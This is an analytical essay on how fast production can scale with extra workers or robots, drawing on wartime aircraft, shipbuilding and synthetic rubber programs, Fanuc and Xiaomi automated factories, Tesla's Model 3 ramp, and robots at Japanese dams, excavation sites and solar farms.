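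More workers could also have shortened the wait for new plants, though probably not by speeding up construction of the buildings alone. Ilzetzki found that investment in buildings increased the floor space in use about nine months later. But builders put up some wartime factories in as little as 30 days, which suggests that waiting for equipment and getting it ready often took longer than construction.

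### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took much longer than that to become useful. Ford began building it in the spring of 1941 and planned to use methods from the car industry to produce one four-engine B-24 an hour. By the end of 1942 it had completed only 56. The plant performed so badly that the government considered taking it over.

Much of the delay came from tooling. Drawings existed for only about 80 percent of the aircraft, and many were inconsistent, because experienced aircraft workers were used to filling the gaps themselves. Ford's engineers redrew the entire bomber, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. Ford also used hard steel dies, as it did for car bodies, which can stamp very large numbers of identical parts but are slow to make and expensive to alter. The Army kept changing the design as it learned from combat.

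Willow Run also had difficulty finding and keeping workers. The plant was about 30 miles from Detroit, with little housing nearby. Many employees had to commute on rationed gasoline and tires they could hardly replace, and the first government dormitories opened only in early 1943. Employment peaked at about 42,000 that summer. According to Ilzetzki, monthly quits at the median aircraft plant peaked at nearly 6 percent of the workforce. At that rate, a plant of Willow Run's size would have had to hire about 2,500 people a month to keep its workforce constant.

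Robots would not have needed houses or tires, and they would not have quit. But in the first three months they would have had few finished dies to work with. Over two years, skilled robot toolmakers at Ford and its suppliers could have made the dies faster and altered them sooner after each design change, so output would have been higher. Physical labor would not have shortened the engineering work of redrawing the bomber, however. Willow Run eventually built B-24s quickly and with few labor hours, but by then the Army wanted the larger B-29.

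Willow Run was slower than many established aircraft plants, but nearly every American aircraft model of the war took more than a year to get from the fifth plane to the five-hundredth.

### Liberty ships

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, between 1941 and 1945. The design used an old-fashioned steam engine because the Navy needed the available turbines and gears. Workers welded large sections of the hull away from the slipway and then joined them, instead of riveting the hull together plate by plate.

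The first Liberty ships took more than a million hours of labor each and about 240 days from keel laying to delivery. By the end of 1943 a typical ship took about half a million hours and 40 days. Building time fell much more than labor did, so the yards were putting nearly three times as much labor into each ship per day, roughly 12,500 hours compared with 4,600. This overstates the change somewhat, since the yards did some of the work on prefabricated sections before laying the keel. In November 1942 one yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel, but only after a great deal of preparation.

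A learning curve describes the fall in labor hours with a simple formula:

h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)

Here h(n) is the hours needed for the nth ship, and b measures how fast the hours fall. Suppose a yard's first ship takes 1.1 million hours and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the hours per ship by 15 percent, which makes b about 0.23. Wartime estimates of this reduction for shipyards ranged from 12 to 24 percent.

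| Ship number | Labor hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100,000 |
| 2 | 935,000 |
| 4 | 795,000 |
| 8 | 676,000 |
| 16 | 574,000 |
| 32 | 488,000 |

After the yard's total output has doubled five times, the same workforce can build ships about 2.25 times as fast. Further gains come slowly because the yard must double its total output for each additional 15 percent saving in hours. To halve the hours again, it would have to reach about its 615th ship.

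This calculation credits experience with every improvement during the building of the ships, but the yards were also adding cranes, welding machines and workshops. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used investment records from the National Archives to account for this added capital, and found that the estimated rate of learning depended on whether he included it. Ilzetzki, citing this work, writes that added capital explains a large part of the shipyards' productivity growth.

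Thompson also found that the yards achieved some of the gain at the expense of quality. Hours saved by poor welding don't show that a yard learned to build the same ship with less work. An earlier draft, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), found that rising output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, was strongly associated with both added capital and lower quality. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

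Suppose capital per labor hour doubled while the yard in the example built its first 32 ships. With the one-third weight for capital that Ilzetzki uses for aircraft, this alone would raise output per labor hour by 26 percent. Experience and everything else would then account for a 79 percent increase rather than 125 percent, and each doubling of cumulative output would save about 11 percent of labor hours per ship instead of 15. Separating capital from experience matters for robots because they could copy a skill from one machine to the next, whereas every new crane has to be built.

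In the first months of the program, skilled welders would have saved training time and probably prevented some defects. They could also have helped finish the slipways, which had to be complete before ships could be launched. Some yards might therefore have produced more within three months, and most could have done so within two years if they had enough steel.

In July 1942 the US government canceled an enormous shipyard that Andrew Higgins was building in New Orleans, because there was too little steel plate for it. More shipbuilders would not have helped at that point. Steelmakers increased the supply of plate partly by rolling it in mills designed for car-body sheet. Skilled workers could have helped with such conversions, but a mill already running day and night could produce more only with more equipment or steel.

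### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of America's natural rubber. The United States had used about 781,000 long tons in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), and its stockpile peaked at 634,000 in April 1942. Synthetic rubber had to make up most of the difference. Production of the main type, GR-S, rose from about 3,700 tons in 1942 to 182,000 in 1943, 670,000 in 1944 and 756,000 in 1945.

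*The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) attributes the first delay in building synthetic rubber plants largely to Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies that would have paid for them. In September 1940 officials warned President Roosevelt that the plants would take 18 months to build. Jones doubted that the country needed so much synthetic capacity and canceled the program in February 1941. He later allowed a smaller one, but at the time of Pearl Harbor nobody had started building a plant for butadiene, the gas that makes up three quarters of GR-S.

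Field argues that a larger stockpile would have been simpler. At the prewar price of 20 cents a pound, enough natural rubber to replace the program's entire wartime output would have cost about $600 million, or $780 million with storage. Building and running the synthetic plants cost more than $2 billion. But Field assumes the price would have stayed the same while the country bought an extra 1.34 million tons, more than all its imports in 1941. Jones said after the war that higher bids would have encouraged growers to hold back rubber in the hope of even better prices. Even at twice the price, though, Field's stockpile would have cost only about $1.4 billion. More workers would not have changed Jones's decision.

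Officials raised the program's target for annual capacity from 400,000 tons in January 1942 to 600,000 in March and 800,000 in April. Time reported that Jones had signed contracts for less than 200,000 tons when he admitted that the first target, due by mid-1943, would not be met before the end of that year. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* credits a War Department troubleshooter with pushing through a ban on further changes in technology in the summer of 1942, which settled the program.

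The plants then had to compete for boilers, valves, pumps, heat exchangers and stainless steel. Refineries making high-octane aviation gasoline needed similar equipment and some of the same raw materials. The rubber program usually had priority, but the official in charge of petroleum resented this and sometimes got his way. In September 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt had appointed to review the program, said it would succeed on time only if its priorities were assured. That December the program's administrator admitted that it was a month behind schedule, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *U.S. Synthetic Rubber* (1942). When a large plant in West Virginia formally opened in 1943, Time reported that only 30 percent of the whole program was complete.

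The two main ways of making butadiene show how much the equipment mattered. Standard Oil of New Jersey had designed the program around petroleum, using a process that nobody had tried on a large scale. After pressure from farm interests and the discovery of spare distilling capacity, officials gave a larger role to alcohol, which needed simpler plants. Field's figures allow a comparison up to June 1944:

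| | Alcohol plants | Petroleum plants |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in operation | 3 | 4 |
| Opening dates | February, July and August 1943 | April and May 1943, February and April 1944 |
| Rated capacity (long tons a year) | 220,000 | 195,000 |
| Output through June 1944 (long tons) | 321,370 | 64,570 |

The alcohol plants opened earlier on average and produced far more than their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants, one of which opened only in August 1944, consistently fell short of theirs. Both groups were built in the same wartime economy, so a general shortage of construction workers cannot easily explain the difference. Field attributes it to the alcohol plants' engineering, which was simpler, and to the fact that they needed less equipment. Suppliers may also have found it easier to fill these plants' small orders without disrupting the aviation gasoline program.

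Construction in West Virginia provides more direct evidence on labor. At the peak, nearly 7,000 men worked there in 12-hour shifts, around the clock, seven days a week. The three units that turned butadiene and styrene into rubber began operating seven months after work started. Rested and more skilled workers might have shortened this somewhat, but construction already continued through nights and weekends.

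Extra workers at the building sites would therefore have added little rubber within three months. Over two years, they could have done more at the companies that made valves, pumps and heat exchangers, by running additional shifts and building new machines. How much more depends on whether those companies lacked workers or were waiting for castings and machine tools, and Field does not trace the shortages that far back. Engineers would still have needed time to get the untested petroleum process working properly.

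When synthetic rubber became plentiful, other shortages limited tire production. Mixtures of synthetic and natural rubber needed longer milling and up to a third more labor than natural rubber alone. From January to August 1944, milling capacity limited total output. A shortage of workers came next, and in early 1945 a shortage of carbon black, a powder that strengthens rubber, forced factories to go from seven days a week to six. Unlimited labor would have raised output immediately only during the worker shortage. Given time, it could also have helped build more mills and carbon black plants.

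Robot labor could not have replaced the natural rubber that manufacturers still needed. Tires for aircraft and heavy trucks could not contain any synthetic rubber, and by the end of 1944 the stockpile of natural rubber was down to about 94,000 tons. In March 1942 Congress had funded a program to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. But guayule takes four years to mature, and rubber trees take six or seven. Farmers plowed up most of the guayule before it could yield much.

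## Factories that run without workers

American aircraft plants of the Second World War stood partly idle because few people worked nights and weekends. A lights-out factory, or dark factory, avoids this problem because all or part of it runs for long periods with no workers on the floor. Fanuc in Japan and Xiaomi in China own plants that come close, and their histories give some idea of how much speed a company gains by not having to staff every machine.

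Automation can keep machines running for more hours, raise output per hour, or shorten the time it takes to build the next factory. The gain from longer hours is limited because a week has only 168 hours. A plant that works one 40-hour shift a week can run at most 168/40 = 4.2 times as long.

| Hours a week before automation | Largest possible gain from running all week |
|---|---|
| 40 (one shift) | 4.2-fold |
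| 80 (two shifts) | 2.1-fold |
| 120 (three shifts, weekends off) | 1.4-fold |
| 168 (continuous) | none |

A 4.2-fold increase is just over two doublings, and a plant can make it only once. The real gain is smaller because a plant that runs all week has to stop its machines for servicing, which a one-shift plant can do at night without losing output. If servicing takes a tenth of the week, the gain falls to 3.8-fold, and the plant needs 3.8 times as much material. Steel mills, oil refineries and chip factories already run day and night and would gain almost nothing. In an economy that reinvests its output, longer hours would also raise the growth rate, by at most the same factor, because each dollar of capital would yield more per year.

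Once its machines ran all week, an industry that keeps doubling would have to rely on higher output per hour and faster construction, which have no such limit.

### Fanuc's robot plants

Fanuc, which makes industrial robots and computer controls for machine tools, is the usual example of robots building robots. The trade association AMT says that Fanuc has operated as a lights-out factory since 2001, builds about 50 robots a day and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives the same figures but attributes them only to "one estimate", and RCR Wireless' *Lights out manufacturing and its impact on society* traces the 30-day figure to a 2003 CNN article.

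Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories* describes unmanned operation only for machining, the cutting of metal parts, and only "for long hours, including nights and weekends", so the 30-day figure is unconfirmed. Two or three days is easier to believe than a month, because a weekend lasts about 60 hours and Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports up to 72 hours of unmanned running at another Japanese plant. The figure of 50 robots a day, or about 1,500 a month, is badly out of date, because Fanuc had the capacity to make 6,000 a month by 2017.

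Fanuc's robots also cast, paint and weld parts, and they assemble and test some electronics without human help. People still assemble machine tool spindles and heavy units, working next to robots designed to be safe around them. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes visiting one of the factories and seeing rows of untended machines and a single worker, who was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment. Fanuc has since also automated some of the setup. According to Fanuc's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, the machines in its motor parts factory change the jaws that grip the metal and top up their own cutting fluid.

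Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes one of these plants. Robots pick raw parts out of a jumbled bin, and driverless carts take them to 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and about as many robots. A camera finds the part and a robot hand clamps it in place for cutting. Other robots remove the rough edges, and a conveyor carries finished parts to the robot factory next door. The company writes that preventing minor stoppages is the key to long unmanned runs. If a camera fails to find a part, for example, the cell tries again instead of waiting for a person. Visual inspection and screw inspection have been harder to automate.

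The Tsukuba site also shows how fast the leading robot maker could add capacity. Fanuc's *Investments in the Construction of Robot Factory* (April 2017) scheduled the buildings for completion in May 2018 and production to start in August. Machining began in September 2018, about 17 months after the announcement. The first phase cost about 63 billion yen ($570 million at the time) and had capacity for 2,000 robots a month, with 4,000 planned later.

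A shortage of robots can hardly explain those 17 months. In 2014 Fanuc's 20 factories at Mount Fuji used about 2,700 robots, and at its 2017 capacity the company could have built that many in less than two weeks. It still had to wait for buildings, machine tools and other factory equipment. Unlimited skilled workers in April 2017 would have added little output within three months, because the machine shops already ran at night. Over two years, those workers could have helped the builders and equipment suppliers finish sooner.

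A new plant may also run below full capacity. Fanuc announced a factory for industrial lasers in April 2016 and opened it in November 2017. Seisanzai Japan's *FANUC opens new laser plant in Mibu* (2017) reported that the plant could make 100 lasers a month when it opened, and that Fanuc expected to need another two to three years to reach 400. Demand may explain part of that wait. Demand for robots also varies. When Fanuc made its 750,000th robot, it was producing about 8,000 a month with capacity for 11,000, according to IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*. A shortage of night workers probably does not explain idle capacity in plants this automated. A lack of orders or purchased parts is more plausible, though IFR does not give the cause.

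Output per hour has risen more slowly than the idea of robots building robots suggests. In 2000 Fanuc opened a plant to make metal cabinets for its robot controllers, which Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* calls the company's first attempt at full automation. Robots handled parts inefficiently, and small stoppages caused delays. A second building, in 2011, had a better layout and kept stocks of parts between machines to reduce waiting. In 2016 a third building of similar size had 25 percent more capacity than the second, and in 2022 Fanuc rebuilt the first with 40 percent more capacity than the third. If the buildings are comparable, capacity per building rose 75 percent in 11 years, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, capacity doubles in nearly 14 years. Some of the gain came from additional cutting machines.

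### Xiaomi's phone factory

Xiaomi, one of the world's three largest smartphone makers, opened a factory in Beijing's Changping district in February 2024. It has 11 production lines and can make about ten million phones a year. The company's founder, Lei Jun, says in a video quoted by New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated." That figure depends on which processes count as key. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reports that a Xiaomi manager put the factory's automation rate at 81 percent and said that 99 percent of its phones come out without defects.

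The lines run around the clock but still need a few workers. Duc (2026) reports in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* that workers load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. Software tracks stocks of parts and orders more. When a machine breaks down, the software sends a repair order to an engineer on the floor, Futu reports. How long a line can run without human intervention is unconfirmed.

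The widely repeated speeds contradict each other. All About Industries reports that the factory completes one phone every second, which would make 31.5 million a year, about three times its stated capacity of ten million. Chiang and Duc give six seconds, which would make only 5.3 million. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* gives 3.15 seconds, calculated from the stated capacity. At that rate, each of the 11 lines would complete a phone about every 35 seconds. The plant's actual output is also unconfirmed. Even at full capacity, it would supply about 6 percent of the 165.2 million phones that Xiaomi shipped in 2025, according to Xiaomi's *2025 Annual Report*.

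Xiaomi first tested its methods in a pilot plant it completed at the end of 2019. CnTechPost's *Xiaomi smart factory Phase II construction began* (2021) describes the plan to test new processes and equipment there repeatedly before using them on a large scale. Construction in Changping began in July 2021, and builders finished the main structure in February 2023. Shi's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* (2024) reports that Lei announced mass production in July 2024. That was three years after construction started and more than four years after the pilot plant was ready.

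Xiaomi says it built its appliance factory in Wuhan in nearly half the usual time. *Xiaomi's Wuhan smart appliance factory begins production after 14-month build* (Peng, 2025) reports that, according to the company, the structure was up within two months, equipment installation started after six, and production began after 11.

| Factory | Starting point | Production began | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
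| Fanuc lasers, Mibu | Announcement, April 2016 | November 2017 | 19 months |
| Fanuc robot parts, Tsukuba | Announcement, April 2017 | September 2018 | 17 months |
| Xiaomi phones, Beijing | Construction, July 2021 | February 2024 | 31 months |
| Xiaomi air conditioners, Wuhan | Contract, August 2024 | October 2025 | 14 months |

These factories make different things, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that plants with fewer workers are faster to build. The unusually automated phone factory took longest. People still built these plants, sometimes working very long hours. On a later extension of Xiaomi's car factory, one shift started at 6:30 a.m. and the other ended at 2 a.m., according to workers at the site cited by Moomoo. Robots could have worked the remaining four and a half hours each night, lengthening the working day by 23 percent.

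Xiaomi's plant is also unusual within China. Shenzhen Government Online counts 35,000 basic "smart factories" in the country, 7,000 advanced ones, more than 230 in the next grade and at least 15 in the highest. Most of these plants still have workers. On average, they raised production efficiency by 22 percent and shortened the development of new products by 29 percent. These are useful gains, but a 22 percent rise in efficiency is less than a third of the way to one doubling. Deloitte puts worldwide sales of industrial robots at roughly 500,000 a year, about the same as in 2021.

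### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors tried to catch up with Japanese carmakers in the 1980s by buying robots. Under its chief executive, Roger Smith, it formed a joint venture with Fanuc to make them. GM's plan never produced a lights-out plant, RCR Wireless reports. Its showpiece factory, Detroit-Hamtramck, opened in 1985 and struggled for months to reach its planned output. Press accounts described robots there spraying paint on each other instead of on the cars, but these accounts don't show how much production the plant lost to each fault.

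In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened an old GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. They installed much less new automation than GM did at Hamtramck and rehired many of the former workers, and the plant soon needed fewer hours of labor per car than GM's other factories. Toyota's managers had workers stop the line when something went wrong and fix the cause. At Hamtramck, GM had to get hundreds of new machines working together before it could find out which of its processes were at fault.

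GM had laid off large numbers of workers early in the decade, so labor was not scarce. More assembly workers would not have raised output because the line kept stopping, though more technicians who could find faults might have. IBM had a similar experience with printers. Its managers had hoped to assemble them without people, but removing the last person cost too much, so they spent the money on designs that were easier to put together.

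### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and planned to build its first mass-market car, the Model 3, there. In a letter quoted by CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shares Details of Model 3 Production Woes in Q3 Earnings Update* (2017), the company said production would be "vastly more automated" than for almost any other car. Tesla originally aimed to make 5,000 cars a week in late 2017 and 10,000 a week during 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model 3 Progress, Gigafactories 1–5, Tesla Insurance* (2017). Fortune's *Why Tesla Model 3 Deliveries Missed the Mark* (2018) gives the lower targets that replaced these.

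| Period | Target | Model 3 output |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | First cars in July | 260 in the quarter, about 20 a week |
| October–December 2017 | 5,000 a week | 2,425 in the quarter, about 190 a week |
| End of March 2018 | 2,500 a week (revised) | Just over 2,000 a week |
| Mid-April 2018 | | 2,270 in the best week |
| End of June 2018 | 5,000 a week (revised) | About 5,000 in the last week |
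| July–September 2018 | 10,000 a week at some point in 2018 | About 4,300 a week on average |

Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week about six months late and then could not sustain that rate for a whole quarter. Its average for July to September, excluding planned shutdowns (Tesla, 2018), was less than half the rate it had originally planned to reach sometime that year.

Batteries held up production first. Each car needed four battery modules, so making 5,000 cars a week required a module every 30 seconds, day and night. Tesla assembled the modules in Nevada on an automated line with four zones. Outside suppliers had done key parts of the first two, and Tesla (2017) wrote that it had to take both over and redesign them significantly. Electrek's *Tesla gives update on Model 3 production* (2018) quotes the company's acknowledgment that production goes only as fast as the slowest part of the supply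 chain.

While Tesla waited for a new automated line from Germany, due to start production in the second quarter of 2018, it had people do some of the module work by hand and added partly automated lines. As the module problems eased, the trouble shifted to final assembly in Fremont, where the system that carried parts to the line did not work properly. In June Tesla set up an extra, much less automated assembly line in a tent outside the factory.

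A robot that Tesla built to lay fiberglass mats on top of its battery packs became notorious. Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) identifies it as "Fluffer Bot". The robot was bad at picking up the soft material, and tests later showed that the car did not need the mats. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted on Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that the company "did go too far on the automation front and automated some pretty silly things." He added that machines still did the vast majority of the work and that some jobs suited people better. The episode is much stronger evidence against automating everything at once, before the process works, than against automation itself.

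Musk had also expected a large gain in output per hour. On Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), he said the factory could approach 10,000 cars a week with almost no further investment, by speeding up robots and adding more at the slowest points. But faster robots could not raise output at Fremont while the factory was short of battery modules.

With unlimited skilled workers from October 2017, Tesla could have assembled modules by hand and rebuilt the faulty zones, and its output would very probably have been higher three months later. The benefit would have shrunk after mid-2018, because Tesla had by then fixed the worst faults itself. Much of what Tesla lacked was engineering skill, which it needed because it had tried to do without assembly workers.

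### Whether better AI removes the causes

Small faults matter so much in automated plants because their effects compound. If a line has 50 steps, with no spare parts stored between them, and each step works 99 percent of the time, only 61 percent of products get through without a stop. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, 95 percent get through. When a part is crooked, a person nudges it into place and carries on, while a conventional robot stops or makes the problem worse.

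Better AI should help a great deal with such faults. Fanuc's cells already repeat a failed step, and a robot that understood what it saw could recover from many more kinds of error. In March 2026 Xiaomi tested AI-controlled robots in its car factory, where they loaded nuts at one workstation for three hours. They kept up with the line's fastest pace of 76 seconds per car and succeeded 90.2 percent of the time. At that pace, with one attempt per car, they would have failed about 14 times in 142 attempts, or once every 13 minutes. That is far too often for an unattended line, though an early trial doesn't show how reliable the robots will eventually become.

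AI could also have shortened the redesign of Tesla's module line, and it might have checked whether the mats were necessary before anyone built a robot to place them. It would have done less to speed up making new equipment and shipping it from Germany. Deloitte lists other obstacles that are partly about information, such as poor data for training robots and old factory systems that do not work with new ones. More capable AI could plausibly do much of the work of removing these obstacles.

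Frequent product changes also make it harder to run a factory without workers. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* describes unattended production as easy for one standard product on a fixed schedule and harder when a plant makes many variants. Siemens sells automation software, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Robots that adapt to a new part without reprogramming would make changes easier, though a new part may still need new molds and tools.

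### Drexler's case for redesigning production around machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* that companies would do better to design the product, the machines and the factory together than to replace factory workers with robots. He says humanoid robots are costly, clumsy and slow, and that mass production already relies on simpler machines that each repeat one motion.

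Drexler illustrates this with a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A company could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each one make whole products, or it could pass each product along a chain of 1,000 devices that perform one motion each. If every device works ten times as fast as a robot, the chain makes ten times as many products. If a device also costs a hundredth as much, the company gets 1,000 times the output per dollar. Drexler assumes these ratios rather than measuring them. The chain also pays off only if the company sells enough identical products to keep it busy.

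Drexler argues that AI matters most for designing machines. Specialized machines are expensive because engineers have to design each one and workshops have to make its unusual parts. AI could design the machines and write the instructions for computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers, which then make the parts with little labor. Drexler cites a Chinese company developing a chess-playing robot. Its arm would have pushed the price to around $40,000, and the company claims that AI-assisted engineering brought the cost down to $1,000.

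Drexler's argument is strongest for output per hour. It is weaker for the time needed to build the next factory, because he ranks assembling unique machines among the least important tasks to automate, given how rarely it happens. This reasoning holds when industry grows by a few percent a year. But if the stock of machines doubled every year, half of all machines in use would be less than a year old, and assembling and installing them would be a large part of all industrial work. Drexler partly answers this in a footnote, where he expects that enormous growth would make it practical to mass-produce the production machines too, with human labor where needed.

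Tesla's module line and the hard steel dies at Willow Run were the kind of specialized equipment he favors, and both were slow to get working. Better design tools might have caught some of the mistakes in advance, but Ford's toolmakers would still have had to cut new dies each time the Army changed the bomber.

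## Robots in construction, installation and maintenance

A factory project goes through five stages before production starts, and maintenance begins once the plant is running. The table shows where robots did paid work by late 2026.

| Stage | Main tasks | Paid work by robots |
|---|---|---|
| Earthworks | Digging, hauling, spreading and compacting soil | Automated fleets at Japanese dams; a few excavators with empty cabs in the United States |
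| Structure | Foundations, concrete, steel, roof | Some formwork and cranes at dams; people do most of the rest |
| Piping and wiring | Drilling, hanging supports, running and connecting pipes and cables | Drilling and floor marking; people make the connections |
| Equipment installation | Moving, leveling, bolting down and connecting machines | Piles and panels at solar farms; very little in factories |
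| Commissioning | Testing, finding faults, adjusting | Very little physical work |
| Maintenance | Inspection, cleaning, replacing parts | Inspection rounds and a few specialized repairs |

Contractors are short of people at nearly every stage of construction. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 42 percent of construction firms said that a shortage of workers, their own or their subcontractors', had delayed projects. Long waits for electrical equipment had delayed projects at 29 percent of firms, and waits for other materials and equipment at 26 percent. Electricians were the hardest craft workers to find, and 81 percent of firms with openings for them reported difficulty, compared with 76 percent of firms with openings for concrete workers. Extra skilled workers would therefore pass the three-month test on many American building sites,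 but robots can so far do only some of these jobs.

### Driverless machines at Naruse Dam

At Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has for years used driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers in ordinary paid work. The dam is 114.5 meters high and 755 meters long. It consists mostly of cemented sand and gravel, which the machines spread and roll in flat layers, so they repeat a few motions over a very large surface.

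*A4CSEL*, by the builders, the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, describes standard construction machines fitted with satellite positioning, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a computer. Kajima recorded how skilled operators drive and used the data to program the machines. Each day, planning software divides the surface among the machines and a control system sends each one its instructions. Each machine then follows a computed route and stops if a person or vehicle comes too close.

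*成瀬ダム堤体打設工事 現場見学会* (2023), in the trade journal 建設機械施工, describes an August 2023 visit to the Naruse Dam site, where people still did some of the work. The machines covered up to 97 percent of a layer's area. They missed some spots with poor satellite reception, and workers compacted the edges with vibrating backhoes because the forms were in the machines' way. People also drove the loaders, and on the day of the visit they drove the dump trucks because of where the work was. Engineers adjusted the machines' routes every day by trial and error.

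Three controllers ran 14 machines day and night from 400 kilometers away, according to Iwate Prefecture's newsletter *美しい県土づくりＮＥＷＳ* (2025). That is almost five machines per controller, though this ratio excludes the drivers of other machines, the mechanics and the engineers. The builders had planned to use 20 to 30 machines.

The fleet once ran for 28 hours and 20 minutes without a break. In May 2023 the site placed 281,000 cubic meters of material, breaking a national record for monthly placement that had stood since 1960. Machines and methods were very different in 1960, so this isn't a clean comparison with human crews. A modern crew working nights might also have broken the record, if Kajima could have found enough operators willing to live in the mountains.

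Naruse also had limits other than labor. The mixing plant had three lines that could each make 360 cubic meters an hour, so it could have produced the sand and gravel mix placed in May 2023 in about ten days of continuous running. Something other than mixing capacity slowed the site, perhaps rain, formwork or work at the edges. Winter was a harder limit. Ohi, Ogura and Matsumoto (2025), in *Construction Example of Japan's Largest Trapezoidal CSG Dam*, report that snow restricts placement to seven months a year. At the pace of May 2023, the dam's 4.85 million cubic meters would take about 17 months of placing, spread over three seasons and more than two years.

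Other Japanese dams have had more mixed results. *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, a collection of cases from Japan's infrastructure ministry, reports that at one site the contractor Taisei found the machines could drive themselves well enough, but faulty equipment and dropped connections kept productivity low. Safety law also prevented the company from automating the heavy dump trucks. 荒木's *自律型コンクリート打設システムに挑戦したDX実証実験* describes autonomous concrete placement at Shin-Maruyama Dam as still in staged trials. One difficulty is detecting from the look of wet concrete where it needs more vibration.

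### Formwork and cranes

How much automation helps depends heavily on the task. The ministry reports that automatic equipment for sliding concrete forms at Naruse made the work five times as efficient with two fifths of the crew. On sloping sections, a similar system was three times as efficient with a fifth of the crew. It is unclear whether "efficient" means speed or output per worker. If it means output per worker, the first system was twice as fast as the old method and the second was 40 percent slower. The visitors in 2023 heard a different figure for the first system, a time saving of one fifth.

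Automating cranes brought much smaller gains. Remote and automatic operation of a tower crane at Naruse raised the speed of concrete placement by 5 percent. At Asuwagawa Dam the contractors automated a cable crane, but skilled operators still moved concrete faster and more accurately. The law also forbids one person from supervising two such cranes, so automation replaced fewer workers than it could have.

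The same dam gained far more from a new type of conveyor belt. It carries concrete down a 38-degree slope at more than twice the rate of a cable crane, and anyone can start it with a button. This supports Drexler's view that redesigning the work around simple machines can beat automating the old method. However, the conveyor is worth installing only where a site needs an enormous amount of concrete in one place.

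### Excavators with empty cabs

Most factory sites are smaller and more varied than a dam. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began running excavators with nobody in the cab on paid projects in Texas and Nevada. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, reports that they do rough earthwork, such as clearing ground and preparing for foundations. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine monitors its own progress and requests help when it gets stuck. Bedrock says people take five years or more to master an excavator, so copying the skill between machines could save a lot of time.

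Bedrock Robotics first spent a year testing on active sites with human supervision. On one project, its excavators dug more than 65,000 cubic yards for a 130-acre factory site and loaded it into human-driven trucks, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. That is about 50,000 cubic meters, less than a fifth of what Naruse placed in its best month.

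Bedrock says its machines are approaching human productivity and rarely need remote intervention. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that the company has not shown how much earth the machines have moved on their own, how often they need help, or how many of them one person can support. Without those figures, nobody can say how much labor the machines save. They also work only in conditions that Bedrock has approved. Construction Dive reports that other types of machine are still to come, as is night work, which is one of the main advantages robots have over people.

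### Solar farms

Solar farm construction most closely resembles the equipment installation stage of building a factory, because the robots there handle manufactured parts. Crews drive steel piles into the ground, mount supports on them, attach the panels and connect the wiring. Robots have taken over parts of the pile driving and panel attachment.

Maximo, a robot developed within the US utility AES, lifts solar panels weighing 75 to 100 pounds onto their supports. Four Maximo robots working alongside union technicians had installed 100 megawatts of panels at the Bellefield site in California by March 2026, according to Robotics 24/7's *Maximo completes 100-megawatt robotic solar installation* (2026). The crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly twice the usual rate in the region.

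In PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026), Maximo's chief commercial officer, Nick Hegeman, puts output at 400 to 500 panels per shift, presumably for each robot. The Robot Report says a crew without robots installs 250 to 300 a day, so the robot is between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. Its output of 24 panels per person per hour means it still needs two or three people working with it. Hegeman also says that robots reach full speed within weeks, whereas human crews take two to three months. On a short project, this faster start could matter as much as the higher speed.

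Robots still install solar panels on a small scale. The Bellefield robots completed about 180,000 installation cycles. At 450 panels per shift, that is 400 robot shifts, or 100 working days for a fleet of four. The 100 megawatts they installed is a tenth of the solar farm's capacity and about 0.2 percent of the large-scale solar capacity that the US government expected the country to add in 2026.

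Australian projects are similar. ARENA, the country's renewable energy agency, is funding LUMI robots from the American company Luminous, with the goal of installing solar panels at more than twice the conventional speed. PV Tech's *AI-powered robot installers exceed targets at Engie’s 250MW solar project in Australia* reports Luminous's claim that its robots exceeded their target rate at the 250-megawatt farm. The robots place the panels, but workers still fasten them (ARENA, 2025). The planned fleet of five robots would install 3.5 megawatts a week, so a farm of that size would take 71 weeks. Luminous would need about 20 robots to finish it in four months.

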